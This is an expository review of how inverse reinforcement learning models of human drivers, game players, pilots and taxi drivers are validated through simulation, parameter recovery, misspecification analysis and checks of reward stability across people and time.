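In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) ran a predictive simulation check on an IRL driver model. Earlier researchers had designed the model so that an automated car's controller could predict how a nearby human would respond to each move the car might make. Siebinga and colleagues used one best-fitting set of weights per driver rather than a posterior distribution, so their check has no tail probability.

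Their data came from highD, which contains 60 drone recordings of German motorways. The average recording covers 416 metres of road, and the average vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds. The drivers did not know about the drones, so they had no reason to drive more carefully than usual. The researchers took every single change to the left-hand lane from 57 of the recordings, 5,581 in all. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward had no feature for that rule.

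The reward had four features. One was the squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's desired speed, which the researchers took to be the highest speed recorded for that car. Two others depended on the car's distance from the centre of the lane and from the edge of the road. The fourth, for collisions, was a smooth hump around every other vehicle, long in the direction of travel and narrow across it. The features had the same shapes for every driver, and only the four weights came from the data. Each lane change had its own weights and agent.

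Fitting failed for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes. In 97% of the failures, the data pushed the speed weight strongly towards the wrong sign, which would mean that the driver preferred to be away from her desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that a feature based on a car's highest speed may not suit real traffic. They also suggest that the fits might have succeeded if the weights had been unable to change sign. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* applies a similar restriction by ruling out negative weights on its costs. This can help the fitting succeed, but it won't correct a feature that describes drivers badly.

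The researchers then put each of the 3,279 fitted agents back into the scene it had learned from, at the same starting point and for the same length of time. All the human drivers in these scenes had changed lane safely.

| What the agent did | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
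| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

These conditions favoured the model. Every agent knew exactly where the surrounding vehicles would go. The researchers had also chosen the shape of the features by trying several on the first 15 lane changes and keeping one that produced the most acceptable manoeuvres. The table leaves out the failed fits. With those included, the model reproduced 24% of the 5,581 lane changes.

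The 18.1% of agents that stayed in lane are the least worrying failures. The researchers had picked scenes in which people changed lane, and a good model that gave each change a probability of 80% would still stay in lane in a fifth of them. This does not explain the crashes and road departures, which together made up 41.7%. The researchers counted any agent that hit something as a collision, even if it had changed lane first, so the share that started the right manoeuvre may be slightly higher than 40.2%.

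The agents that did change lane left less room, on average, than people did. Siebinga and colleagues measured this partly by time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They used its inverse, which rises with danger. At the moment of changing lane it averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the agents, equivalent to collisions about 5 and 2 seconds away. The time gap, which is how long the car would take to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead, averaged 1.05 seconds for people and 0.85 for the agents. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance (p < 0.001). But both are small relative to the spread between individual lane changes (0.30 and 0.23 standard deviations), so a minority of very close passes probably accounts for much of the difference in the averages.

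The agents that stayed in lane also followed other cars differently from people. Most closed in and tailgated, whereas a human driver drifts back and forth around a preferred distance.

A single error score could have hidden most of this. Cars in neighbouring lanes are only a few metres apart, so an agent that sideswipes its neighbour may still be very close to the human's path. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend first sorting simulated behaviour by manoeuvre, then measuring distances and timing only within each type of manoeuvre.

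### Why a normal lane change taught the agents to crash

To find the cause, the researchers watched replays of randomly selected agents. Many of those that crashed had learned from a driver who moved left into the hump around another vehicle. People often do this safely, because a nearby car travelling at a similar speed poses little danger. But the hump depends only on distance, so the move counts as risky in the model, and the only way to fit a driver who made it is to give the collision feature a low weight.

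A simplified example shows how that leads to a crash. Suppose the collision feature is 0.2 behind a lorry and 0.6 in the left lane, and each unit of it lowers the reward by w. The model's planning horizon is too short for moving left to bring any gain in speed, so the reward for moving is 0.4w lower than for staying. Under the softmax rule, the probability of moving is 12% if w is 5 and 45% if w is 0.5. The driver did move, so the low weight fits better.

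Unlike the softmax rule, the simulated agent always takes the better option. With w at 0.5, staying is still better by 0.2, so the agent remains behind the lorry and catches up with it. Suppose that braking in time lowers the reward by 3 through lost speed, and that a crash would raise the collision feature by 1 and so lower the reward by w. The agent brakes if w is 5, but drives into the lorry if w is 0.5, because the crash then lowers the reward by less than braking does.

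The human in this example was a careful driver. Siebinga and colleagues expect that, with a sensible weight set by hand, the same hump would cause errors only in the timing of lane changes. Fitting made the flaw worse because the weight was the only number that could be adjusted to compensate for the hump's wrong shape. They recommend features based on time to collision instead. A car in the left lane at the same speed would then add no penalty for moving over, and an ordinary lane change would no longer lower the weight.

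A missing feature distorts the remaining weights in a similar way. Suppose a driver values following Germany's keep-right rule at 2 and loses 1 by moving right into a slower lane. Moving right is worth 1 more to her than staying, so she does it 73% of the time. If speed is the only feature in the fitted reward, the reward can match that figure only by making slower driving worth +1, which fits the data perfectly but gives the weight the wrong sign. On a road without the rule, the model would still predict that she moves right 73% of the time, although the true figure is 27%. More lane-change data from the same motorway would not expose the error, but a simulation might, because an agent with this reward would slow down on an empty road, which people don't do.

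Gaps in the recordings can have the same effect as gaps in the features. The drivers in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* were nearly always at cruising speed, but the vehicle that would use the reward has to start from rest, so the researchers drew a quarter of their samples from moments when the speed was below 0.6 metres per second. Without these samples, the learned reward would not have penalised standing still.

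### What the failure does not settle

A failed simulation shows that something in the fitted model is wrong, but the fault may not be in the reward. The agents of Siebinga and colleagues planned five video frames ahead at 25 frames per second. In that fifth of a second, a car at the average recorded speed travels six metres. People pull out to overtake a lorry because of what will happen many seconds later. One replay involved a driver who joined a slow, crowded left lane to pass a lorry further ahead, and no choice of reward weights could make that worthwhile within six metres. Even an agent with a perfectly accurate reward might crash if it planned only that far ahead.

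Each agent also had only one lane change to learn from. The researchers doubt that more examples would have helped much, since better weights cannot fix a bad feature. They kept the short horizon partly to make fitting tractable and left longer horizons to later work. They diagnosed the collisions by watching replays and did not refit the model with a better collision feature, so it is unclear how many of the 875 collisions came from the hump and how many from the horizon.

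The choice rule also changed between fitting and simulation. The fitting method allowed for imperfect human choices, while the simulated agents always maximised their reward. Some agents might have changed lane if they had sampled their actions with softmax probabilities, and the researchers suggest adding randomness as a possible improvement. The 41.7% figure applies to this combination of features, horizon and choice rule, and is not a failure rate for IRL in general.

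### The nearest of three guesses

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported much better results on a different motorway, US Highway 101. They inferred a separate reward for each of 100 drivers. For each five-second scene, they generated about 30 smooth candidate paths by combining a target lane with a target speed, and used the reward to assign each path a probability. They then measured the distance from the driver's real position after five seconds to the nearest endpoint among the three most probable paths.

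The average distance was 2.07 metres, compared with 2.68 for a single reward shared by all drivers, 4.50 for a pair of standard rule-based models, and 4.99 for assuming constant velocity. These predictions are useful, since a lane on that highway is 3.66 metres wide, but the test is far easier to pass than a replay.

The score uses what the driver actually did to choose among the model's guesses. If the three most probable paths lead to the left lane, the current lane and the right lane, the model gets credit for the correct lane whatever the driver does. The rule-based models produced only one path each, so the model with inferred rewards gets two extra guesses.

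Another is that the reward is only used to rank ready-made paths, all of them smooth, and each new scene starts from the driver's true position, so small errors can't build up. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measured how much this can matter, using a conventional predictor without IRL at a busy junction in Frankfurt. The share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 1.4% when the predictor planned six seconds of driving at once to 14% when it replanned every half second from wherever its last decision had taken it.

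Huang and colleagues also fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand, because this gave better predictions than learning it. The weight that went wrong in the German replays was therefore not inferred. The training and test scenes are also not fully separate. Each car was in view for about 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut this into 50 five-second scenes, which would last 250 seconds end to end, so the scenes must overlap heavily. They used a random 35 scenes for fitting and the other 15 for testing.

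Huang and colleagues claim only what their test supports. They write that the reward only scores candidate paths, and that whether it could drive an agent in the usual sense "requires further investigation". Tests of prediction alone remain common. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used IRL on the highD recordings to predict when a driver would cut into a tight gap. At best, the model caught 49% of the real cut-ins, and 51% of the cut-ins it predicted happened, compared with 4.4% for an earlier model. The study did not run the fitted drivers in simulation.

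### Later models in control of the car

Since 2025, several groups have put IRL driving models in control of simulated cars, and the problem is smaller but remains. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner called DriveIRL, which, much like Huang's model, generates candidate paths and picks the one with the highest inferred reward. Its reward came from 1,360 hours of expert driving instead of a single lane change. In 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas, it caused a collision in about 1%. In 134 difficult scenes where another car cut in sharply, it collided in 34%.

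Using a safety filter to remove dangerous paths before choosing among the rest with the inferred reward reduced the 34% to 16%. Generating the candidate paths with a search program that had its own hand-written penalty for collisions reduced it to 19%. That search program crashed in 31% of the difficult scenes when it drove without the inferred reward, so sharp cut-ins are hard for other methods too. The other cars in these simulations followed their recorded paths and could not react, which may have made some collisions unavoidable. On real roads, though, the safety driver had to take over from plain DriveIRL every 1.4 miles on average, compared with every 18 miles for the version with the search program.

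Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, went further and let their model drive every car in the scene at once. They used Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL, in which one neural network drives and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish its driving from that of real people. The driving network earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as human. After ten seconds at roundabouts, junctions and merges, 0.65% of the simulated cars had collided and 0.23% had left the road. A model that copied human actions directly had rates of 10.61% and 5.88%. The typical position error was almost the same, at 13.6 metres for the adversarial model and 14.4 for the copying model, so a test of distance alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

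In the first version of the adversarial model, cars drove off the road at once. The discriminator usually recognised simulated driving, so the average reward was negative, and a car that left the road stopped collecting penalties. If every step brings −2 and a trip lasts 50 steps, driving to the end totals −100, while leaving at the first step totals only −2. The researchers added 5 to the reward for every step, which changes those totals to +150 and +3. Adding a constant normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but not when an agent can end the trip early.

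Much of the cars' incentive to stay on the road therefore came from a number the researchers chose, as with Huang's collision weight of −10. In a follow-up paper, *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a fixed constant is unreliable. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to avoid a crash even though the human driving data hasn't changed. The researchers now adjust the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a level they set in advance.

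## Laboratory decision tasks: simulating from a fitted model and fitting it again

Each set of weights in the German replays came from a single lane change, which may be too little data for the fitting method to find the right weights even if the model is correct. An analyst can check this without recording more drivers. She simulates drivers with weights she has chosen, then tests whether her method recovers those weights from the simulated driving. This test, called parameter recovery, is routine in psychology laboratories, where researchers fit models to people's long series of simple choices.

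*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes three steps: simulate data with known parameters, fit the model to those data, and compare the recovered values with the true ones. In its example, a player chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out on 20% and 80% of plays. The model has a learning rate, which sets how far each outcome shifts the player's estimate of a machine, and a consistency parameter β, which is 1/σ in the softmax choice rule. Over 1,000 simulated players, the fits recovered β well between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range, since raising an already very high β barely changes a player's behavior. The fits also recovered the learning rate less accurately when β was outside that range.

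Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating with parameters in the range fitted to real people. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, a study of choices between sooner and later rewards, took each set of parameters from one real participant's fit, which preserved any dependence between the parameters. The simulated participants also completed the same experiment as the real ones.

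The simulation should also use the same amount of data as the real experiment. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own decisions, simulated 25,000 trials per participant, and the true and recovered values correlated above 0.97 for all six parameters. With 200 trials, the number in one of its real experiments, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85. Recovered values can also be biased even when the correlation is high. If every recovered weight were half the true one, the correlation would still be 1, so Wilson and Collins advise plotting the values as well.

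They also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters correlate when the true ones did not, since such a correlation suggests that the parameters trade off. Suppose an analyst simulates many drivers at the junction, each with her own weights for the highway and the harbour, and refits both weights starting from zero. Because a driver's choices reveal only the highway weight plus 0.9 times the harbour weight, the fit returns about 0.55 for the highway and 0.50 for the harbour whenever that sum is 1, whatever her two weights were. Across drivers, the two recovered weights are therefore perfectly correlated.

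Recovery can therefore reveal observationally equivalent rewards, but only if the analyst leaves both weights free. If she fixes the harbour weight at zero in both the simulation and the fit, she recovers the correct highway weight every time and sees no sign of the ambiguity.

### Whether the right model wins

Researchers often fit several rival models and keep the one with the best score after a penalty for extra parameters. Model recovery tests this selection method. The analyst simulates data from each model, fits every model to each data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data scores best.

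Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot-machine player. The simplest pressed buttons at random, perhaps with a bias to one side. The most complex had four parameters and combined learning from outcomes with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. When choices were noisy, the comparison always picked the random model for data that model had generated, but it picked the four-parameter model for that model's data only 30% of the time. An analyst with real data needs the reverse probability, that the chosen model generated the data. If all five models were equally likely beforehand, that probability was 54% for the random model and 97% for the four-parameter model. With less noise, the models were much easier to distinguish.

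*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* simulated 120 data sets from each of two models, with parameters in the range fitted to participants. Model comparison picked the correct model for 104 of the data sets from one model and 101 from the other. In the Google Maps study, two assumptions about how far ahead drivers plan predicted routes almost equally well. A similar test could have shown whether the recorded trips could distinguish them.

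Even a reliable comparison ranks only the models the analyst included, and the best of them may still be a bad model. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in which a simulated learner plays a game where the better option sometimes becomes the worse one. A model that merely repeats recent choices fits this learner better than a model that stays after a win and switches after a loss, because the learner often repeats its choices. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so it never learns to switch when it plays the game, and it fails a predictive simulation check despite its better score. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* likewise treats failure to generate the effect of interest as grounds for rejecting a model, and regards this check as a complement to model comparison.

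### People crossing a simulated road

An IRL model whose reward is a neural network is much harder to recover than a two-parameter learning model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested part of such a model on people playing two computer games.

In the first game, 52 people had 30 seconds per round to reach the top of a map by crossing roads full of cars. They could move in four directions or wait. They scored points for progress and for the time left over, and lost between 100 and 1,000 points for a collision. In the second game, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane road and earned points more quickly the faster they drove. A crash ended 72% of those rounds. Together, the two groups played nearly 10,000 rounds.

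Standard IRL assumes that players look ahead without limit. Kim and colleagues instead gave each player one reward and four policies that differ in how many steps of that reward they add up explicitly: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the crossing game, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in the overtaking game. Each policy uses its own neural network to estimate the value of all later steps. After fitting the reward and policies, the researchers froze them and fitted another network, the router, which weights the four policies according to the situation, so a player can look two steps ahead in traffic and ten on the pavement.

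The researchers held back some maps and traffic scenarios and scored each model's predictions of the players' next actions:

| Model | Crossing: correct actions | Crossing: negative log-likelihood | Overtaking: correct actions | Overtaking: negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth weights fixed within each round | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
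| Depth weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Copying actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Letting the depth vary within a round improved every score. In the crossing game, one fixed depth already gave most of the gain in correct actions, while in the overtaking game the largest gain came from varying the depth with the situation.

The best IRL model was still a poor predictor. Assigning equal probability to all five actions would give a negative log-likelihood of 1.61, barely worse than the model's 1.58 and 1.51. Players in the overtaking game pressed nothing at 79% of the held-out moments, so always predicting "nothing" would have been right more often than any of the IRL models. The study shows that a more flexible account of planning helps IRL, but much of the players' behavior remains unexplained.

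To test recovery, the researchers used each player's fitted policies and router to simulate play on the same maps or traffic scenarios that the player had faced, then fitted a new router to the simulated behaviour. The new routers reproduced the ranking of players by depth shift, the change in planning depth near a vehicle, well, with a correlation of 0.90 in the crossing game and 0.72 to 0.84 across three training runs of the overtaking game. They reproduced how much depth varies with the situation less well in the crossing game, with a correlation of 0.59.

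The researchers also simulated players whose depth did not depend on the situation, so the true value of this second quantity was zero. The refitted routers still gave a median of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original simulated players. In the real data, more anxious people appeared to vary their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but the simulated players with no such variation showed a similar correlation of −0.24. Kim and colleagues conclude that differences in people's overall mix of depths could explain the link with anxiety. Without this control, the correlation would have looked like evidence about how anxious people adapt their planning to traffic.

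The depth shift was not a stable measurement, even though it was recovered well. When the researchers retrained the whole overtaking model on the same players from a different random start, the depth shifts from any two runs correlated at only about 0.20. The recovery test did not reveal this because it held the policies fixed and refitted only the router. It also could not rule out that players chose more erratically near cars, which can look like a change in depth.

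It is unclear exactly what "depth" measures. If the estimates of later value were exact, all four policies would learn from the same signal on average, no matter how many steps they added up. Some of the difference between them therefore comes from errors in those estimates, and Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

The test did not check whether the inferred reward was accurate. That would require simulating players with a known reward, running the entire fitting procedure on their behaviour, and comparing the inferred reward with the known one. Kim and colleagues describe their inferred reward as a summary of a player's values within one game, and do not claim that it is the true reward or that it would transfer to different conditions.

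### A wrong discount factor that recovery cannot detect

Even if refitting recovered the whole model, including the reward, this would be what Wilson and Collins call a best-case scenario, because the simulated people follow the fitted model exactly.

Suppose someone values a goal two steps away at 10 and has a discount factor of 0.5 per step, so the goal is worth 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to her now. Her alternative is an immediate reward known to be worth 2.5 to her, and she has no other choices to make on the way, so under the softmax rule she picks each option half the time. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that she values the goal at 2.5/0.9², or about 3.09. His model fits her choices perfectly. If he simulates people who value the goal at 3.09 and have a discount factor of 0.9, then refits with 0.9, he recovers 3.09, even though this is less than a third of the value she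 actually places on the goal.

The error would show if the goal moved one step closer. Its influence on her would rise to 5, and she would choose it 92% of the time, but the analyst would calculate an influence of 3.09 × 0.9, or 2.78, and predict 57%.

He could try to estimate the discount factor and the value together. This fails if he observes only choices about a goal two steps away, because any pair whose value times the squared discount factor equals 2.5 fits equally well. A recovery test with both parameters free would reveal this trade-off. If he also observed her choices when the goal was one step away, he would see the goal's influence fall from 5 to 2.5 over the extra step, which implies a discount factor of 0.5 and a value of 10. This works only if she discounts by the same proportion at each step.

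*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) uses differences between people instead. It assumes that several experts share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, it treats doctors who wean patients off treatment more aggressively as having a shorter horizon, because they prioritize immediate changes in the patient's state. The method depends on the reward being shared. If these doctors were instead more worried about side effects, it would wrongly infer a short horizon from their behavior.

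An analyst can also simulate people who break his assumptions. If he simulates the person with a discount factor of 0.5 and refits with 0.9, he gets 3.09 instead of 10, which shows how much the assumption matters. Wilson and Collins similarly simulated slot-machine players who favoured the left-hand machine. A model without this bias recovered the learning rate and β poorly, and adding the bias made both estimates much more accurate. But this approach only measures the effect of errors that the analyst has thought of.

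### How errors in the human model become errors in reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the assumed behavioural model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the two models agree.

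They first show that no such limit holds in general. In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She picks 0.9, so the analyst infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9 than their reward implies. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick from it, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. Yet a pick of 0.9 is now strong evidence that θ is near 0, and the analyst's answer is at the wrong end of the scale.

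Hong and colleagues prove that someone like this exists for any data set with continuous actions, however small the divergence. Even when every recorded action is the person's most likely one, the squared error in the reward parameters can exceed half of its largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide exactly with the actions in the data.

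Their second result rules out such quirks and gives a limit:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. The right side is the divergence between the true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃, averaged over the states the person visits and multiplied by 2/c. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate has gone up. Hong and colleagues consider the condition natural for many policies, but also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

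The limit is useful only if c is not too small. For the driver at the junction, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the highway. If the highway's weight must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.10 and the multiplier 2/c is about 19. If the weight can be as high as 10, c falls to about 0.000045 and the multiplier rises to about 44,000, so a tiny error in the behavioural model allows a huge error in the reward.

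An analyst also can't calculate the limit for real people, because the divergence has to be measured at the true reward, which is unknown. In the discounting example, the assumed model matches the person's choices perfectly at the inferred value of 3.09. But at the true value of 10, it predicts that she will choose the goal 99.6% of the time, when she actually chooses it 50% of the time, a divergence of about 2.1.

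Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, first in small grid mazes. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the behavioural model, without sudden jumps. The researchers then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The parameter to be inferred was the pad's horizontal position, which the researchers knew because they had set it.

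The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed near-perfect play might well infer that the landing pad was closer than it was. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect play, then mixed in the human policy with increasing probability. The error in the inferred pad position fell as that probability rose.

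This is encouraging, but the experiment improved the behavioural model by blending it with the correct answer, which researchers studying real drivers or doctors don't have. Their models might improve in one respect and get worse in another. The experiment also had only one unknown number. The theory assumes that perfect knowledge of the person's behavioural model would leave exactly one reward that fits best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that relying on the limit when its condition fails could produce very bad inferences that nobody notices.

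Later results are less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that strong log-concavity is a hard condition to interpret, and find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor when potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The assumption of a unique reward excludes this case.

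The road-crossing study allows a rough check with real people, because its two main methods rest on different assumptions about planning. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that standard adversarial IRL and their variable-depth model inferred for the same player. The average correlation was 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Retraining either method from a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88 respectively, so changing the planning assumption made only slightly more difference than changing the random start. But both methods are based on softmax choice, so they may share its errors. Correlation also misses errors of scale. If every goal were two steps away, the analyst who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would underestimate every value by 69%, yet his values would correlate perfectly with the true ones.

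## Pilots and taxi drivers: whether inferred rewards agree across people and time

Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that two methods inferred for the same game player. This was a test of stability, which is whether an inferred reward stays the same when something else changes. Analysts can make four such comparisons, and a disagreement means something different in each.

Analysts can split one person's record into random halves and fit each half. Any disagreement then comes from too little data or an unreliable fitting procedure. If the driver at the junction has a record of 100 mornings, the two halves would typically give highway weights about 0.45 apart by chance alone, which is a lot for a weight of 1. Analysts can also compare sessions, such as January and June, but the difference may then also reflect anything that changed in between, such as the driver's tastes, skill or mood,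 or the roads. A difference between sessions means little unless it is larger than the difference between random halves.

Comparing demonstrators shows whether one reward can describe a whole group. Analysts can also change the dataset or their modelling choices, such as the features, the starting values or the rule for who counts as an expert. If the inferred reward changes with those modelling choices, it depends partly on the analyst.

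### Putting the weights on a common scale

Suppose an analyst infers in January that the driver's reward falls by 0.1 for each minute of travel and by 0.5 for each dollar of toll, and in June that it falls by 0.2 and 1.0. Both weights have doubled, but in both months she would accept five extra minutes to save a dollar. Because the analyst fixed the noise σ at 1, a driver who chooses more consistently gets larger weights on every feature. The ratio between the weights is therefore a better guide to her tastes than either weight alone. When the only feature is "drove on the highway", there is no ratio, and the analyst can't tell a stronger liking for the highway from less noise.

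Rewards also need a common zero, since adding 3 to every action's reward changes no choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) requires the rewards of all actions to add up to a fixed total, because otherwise the distance between two rewards has no definite value. In problems with many steps, the analyst also has to cancel any potential-based shaping, as the EPIC distance does. The features also need consistent units. If an analyst divides each month's tolls by that month's spread, the toll weight will change whenever the spread does, even if the driver's preferences stay the same.

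### Two definitions of an expert flight

In *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026) looked for small deviations from good practice in 3,325 landing approaches. The approaches came from Airbus A319 and A330 flights from Lhasa to Chengdu by several Chinese airlines. None had set off a standard safety alarm, so the researchers had no list of good and bad flights to learn from.

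They sorted each second of flight into one of 27 states, by combining three categories each of vertical speed, turning and acceleration. In state 13 the aircraft descends at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute and holds its heading and speed. The reward had ten features, one for each of the nine categories and one for state 13.

The "experts" were the 20% of training flights that spent the largest share of their time in state 13. These 541 flights spent an average of 95.4% of their time there, compared with 92.6% for the other 2,119. An average approach lasted 135 seconds, so the difference is about four seconds. The comparison is between flights rather than pilots, so the same pilot may have flown in both groups.

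The researchers then chose experts by a different rule, the smoothness of the raw flight readings, and inferred the reward again. Only 6.2% of flights qualified under both rules. This appears to be a share of all flights, since two unrelated selections of 20% would have 4% of all flights in common. If so, the two expert groups shared about three in ten of their members.

The two rewards ranked the 27 states almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.91. This correlation is the share of state pairs that the two rewards rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.91 means they agree on about 95% of pairs. The correlations also stayed above 0.91 with the cut-off for experts anywhere between the top 10% and the top 50%.

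When Chen and colleagues restarted the fitting from 15 random starting points, the resulting rewards had an average correlation of 0.892. Rewards from their standard run had a correlation of only 0.818 with those from a run that continued until it had fully converged. Changing the definition of an expert therefore made no more difference than restarting the program. State 13 ranked first from every starting point, and two states that differ from it only in vertical speed were always in the top three. The order further down is less certain, and seven of the 27 states never occurred in the data.

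Chen and colleagues explain the agreement by the fitting method, which matches a group's average feature counts and ignores who is in the group. But almost any group of these flights would have similar averages. In a simple softmax choice between state 13 and everything else, the inferred reward for state 13 is 3.0 higher using the expert flights and 2.5 higher using the remaining flights, so state 13 ranks first in both cases. A useful control would be to fit a reward to the flights with the least time in state 13. If that reward gave the same ranking, the ranking would describe ordinary flying on this route and not expertise.

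The pilots also work from similar manuals, which tell them to fly a steady approach. The researchers used those manuals to define state 13. If two groups of pilots follow the same instructions, their inferred rewards will be similar whatever the pilots personally care about.

The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret than their ranking. Holding heading and holding speed each had a weight of 1.12, while a stable descent had 0.69. But the flights left the middle category for vertical speed far more often than those for heading and speed, and a wider category would have raised the weight for descent. The weights therefore don't establish that expert pilots care 1.6 times as much about heading as about descent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of the category's width from other explanations, such as workload and weather.

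### A detection test built around the same state

The study also reports that a score based on the inferred reward detected abnormal flights much better than one based on a hand-written reward (0.941 versus 0.685). Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal flight scores worse than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The researchers made the 510 abnormal flights by altering recordings of normal flights. They changed the vertical speed in a third, exaggerated the deviations from the landing path in another third, and added a rolling motion to the rest. An experienced instructor pilot agreed that the three patterns resembled the early signs of real unstable approaches. However, the researchers kept an altered flight only if the change cut the time spent in state 13 by more than 5% in the altered stretch.

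The labels were therefore not independent of the expert selection. The expert flights spent a lot of time in state 13, and the abnormal flights had lost some of that time. The share of time in state 13 scored 0.926 without any IRL, and a measure of how many different states a flight passed through scored 0.936. The inferred reward added 0.005 to that, so most of its advantage over the hand-written reward comes from how poor the hand-written one was.

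Chen and colleagues call this a controlled stress test and do not claim it validates the method on real abnormal flights. They argue that the reward is useful mainly because it identifies which part of the procedure went wrong and at which second. That may be true, but testing it would require something like instructors' grades of real approaches, given without reference to state 13.

### Taxi drivers whose earnings rose

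While the pilot study compared groups of flights, *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019) followed the same people over time. It used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, to study how drivers without a passenger look for one. The study divided the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals. In each interval, a driver could stay put or move to a neighbouring square.

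Ten features described each place and time. Four were personal, such as the distance from the driver's home and the time left in the shift. The other six, which the researchers called habit features, included the usual number of pickups, the average length of trips, the traffic, and the distances to the train station and airport. The researchers inferred a separate set of weights for each driver in each month.

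The researchers began with the 3,000 drivers who earned the most per hour in each month, because the method assumes that a driver has settled on a policy. Of these, 2,151 were in the top group in both July and December 2016. They compared the 200 whose earnings had risen most with 200 whose earnings had barely changed. No weight changed significantly for the drivers with steady earnings. For those whose earnings had risen, no weight changed significantly at first, but after more than three months the weights on pickups, trip time and traffic had all shifted. The weights on personal features stayed the same.

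In *DHPA*, the later and longer version of the study, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) corrected for the number of tests, after which only the shifts in pickups and traffic remained significant. They also added 200 drivers whose earnings had fallen most. Most of these drivers' habit weights changed too, so shifting weights accompanied both rising and falling earnings. The researchers suggest that the added drivers tried new strategies that didn't work.

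The result for the steady earners doesn't show that individual drivers' weights stayed the same, because the tests compared group averages. If 100 drivers' weights rose by 1 and the other 100 fell by 1, the average change would be zero and the tests would detect no change. Pan and colleagues report that for each feature about half of these drivers' weights rose and half fell. Stable drivers measured with some noise would produce that pattern, but so would drivers who had all changed in different directions.

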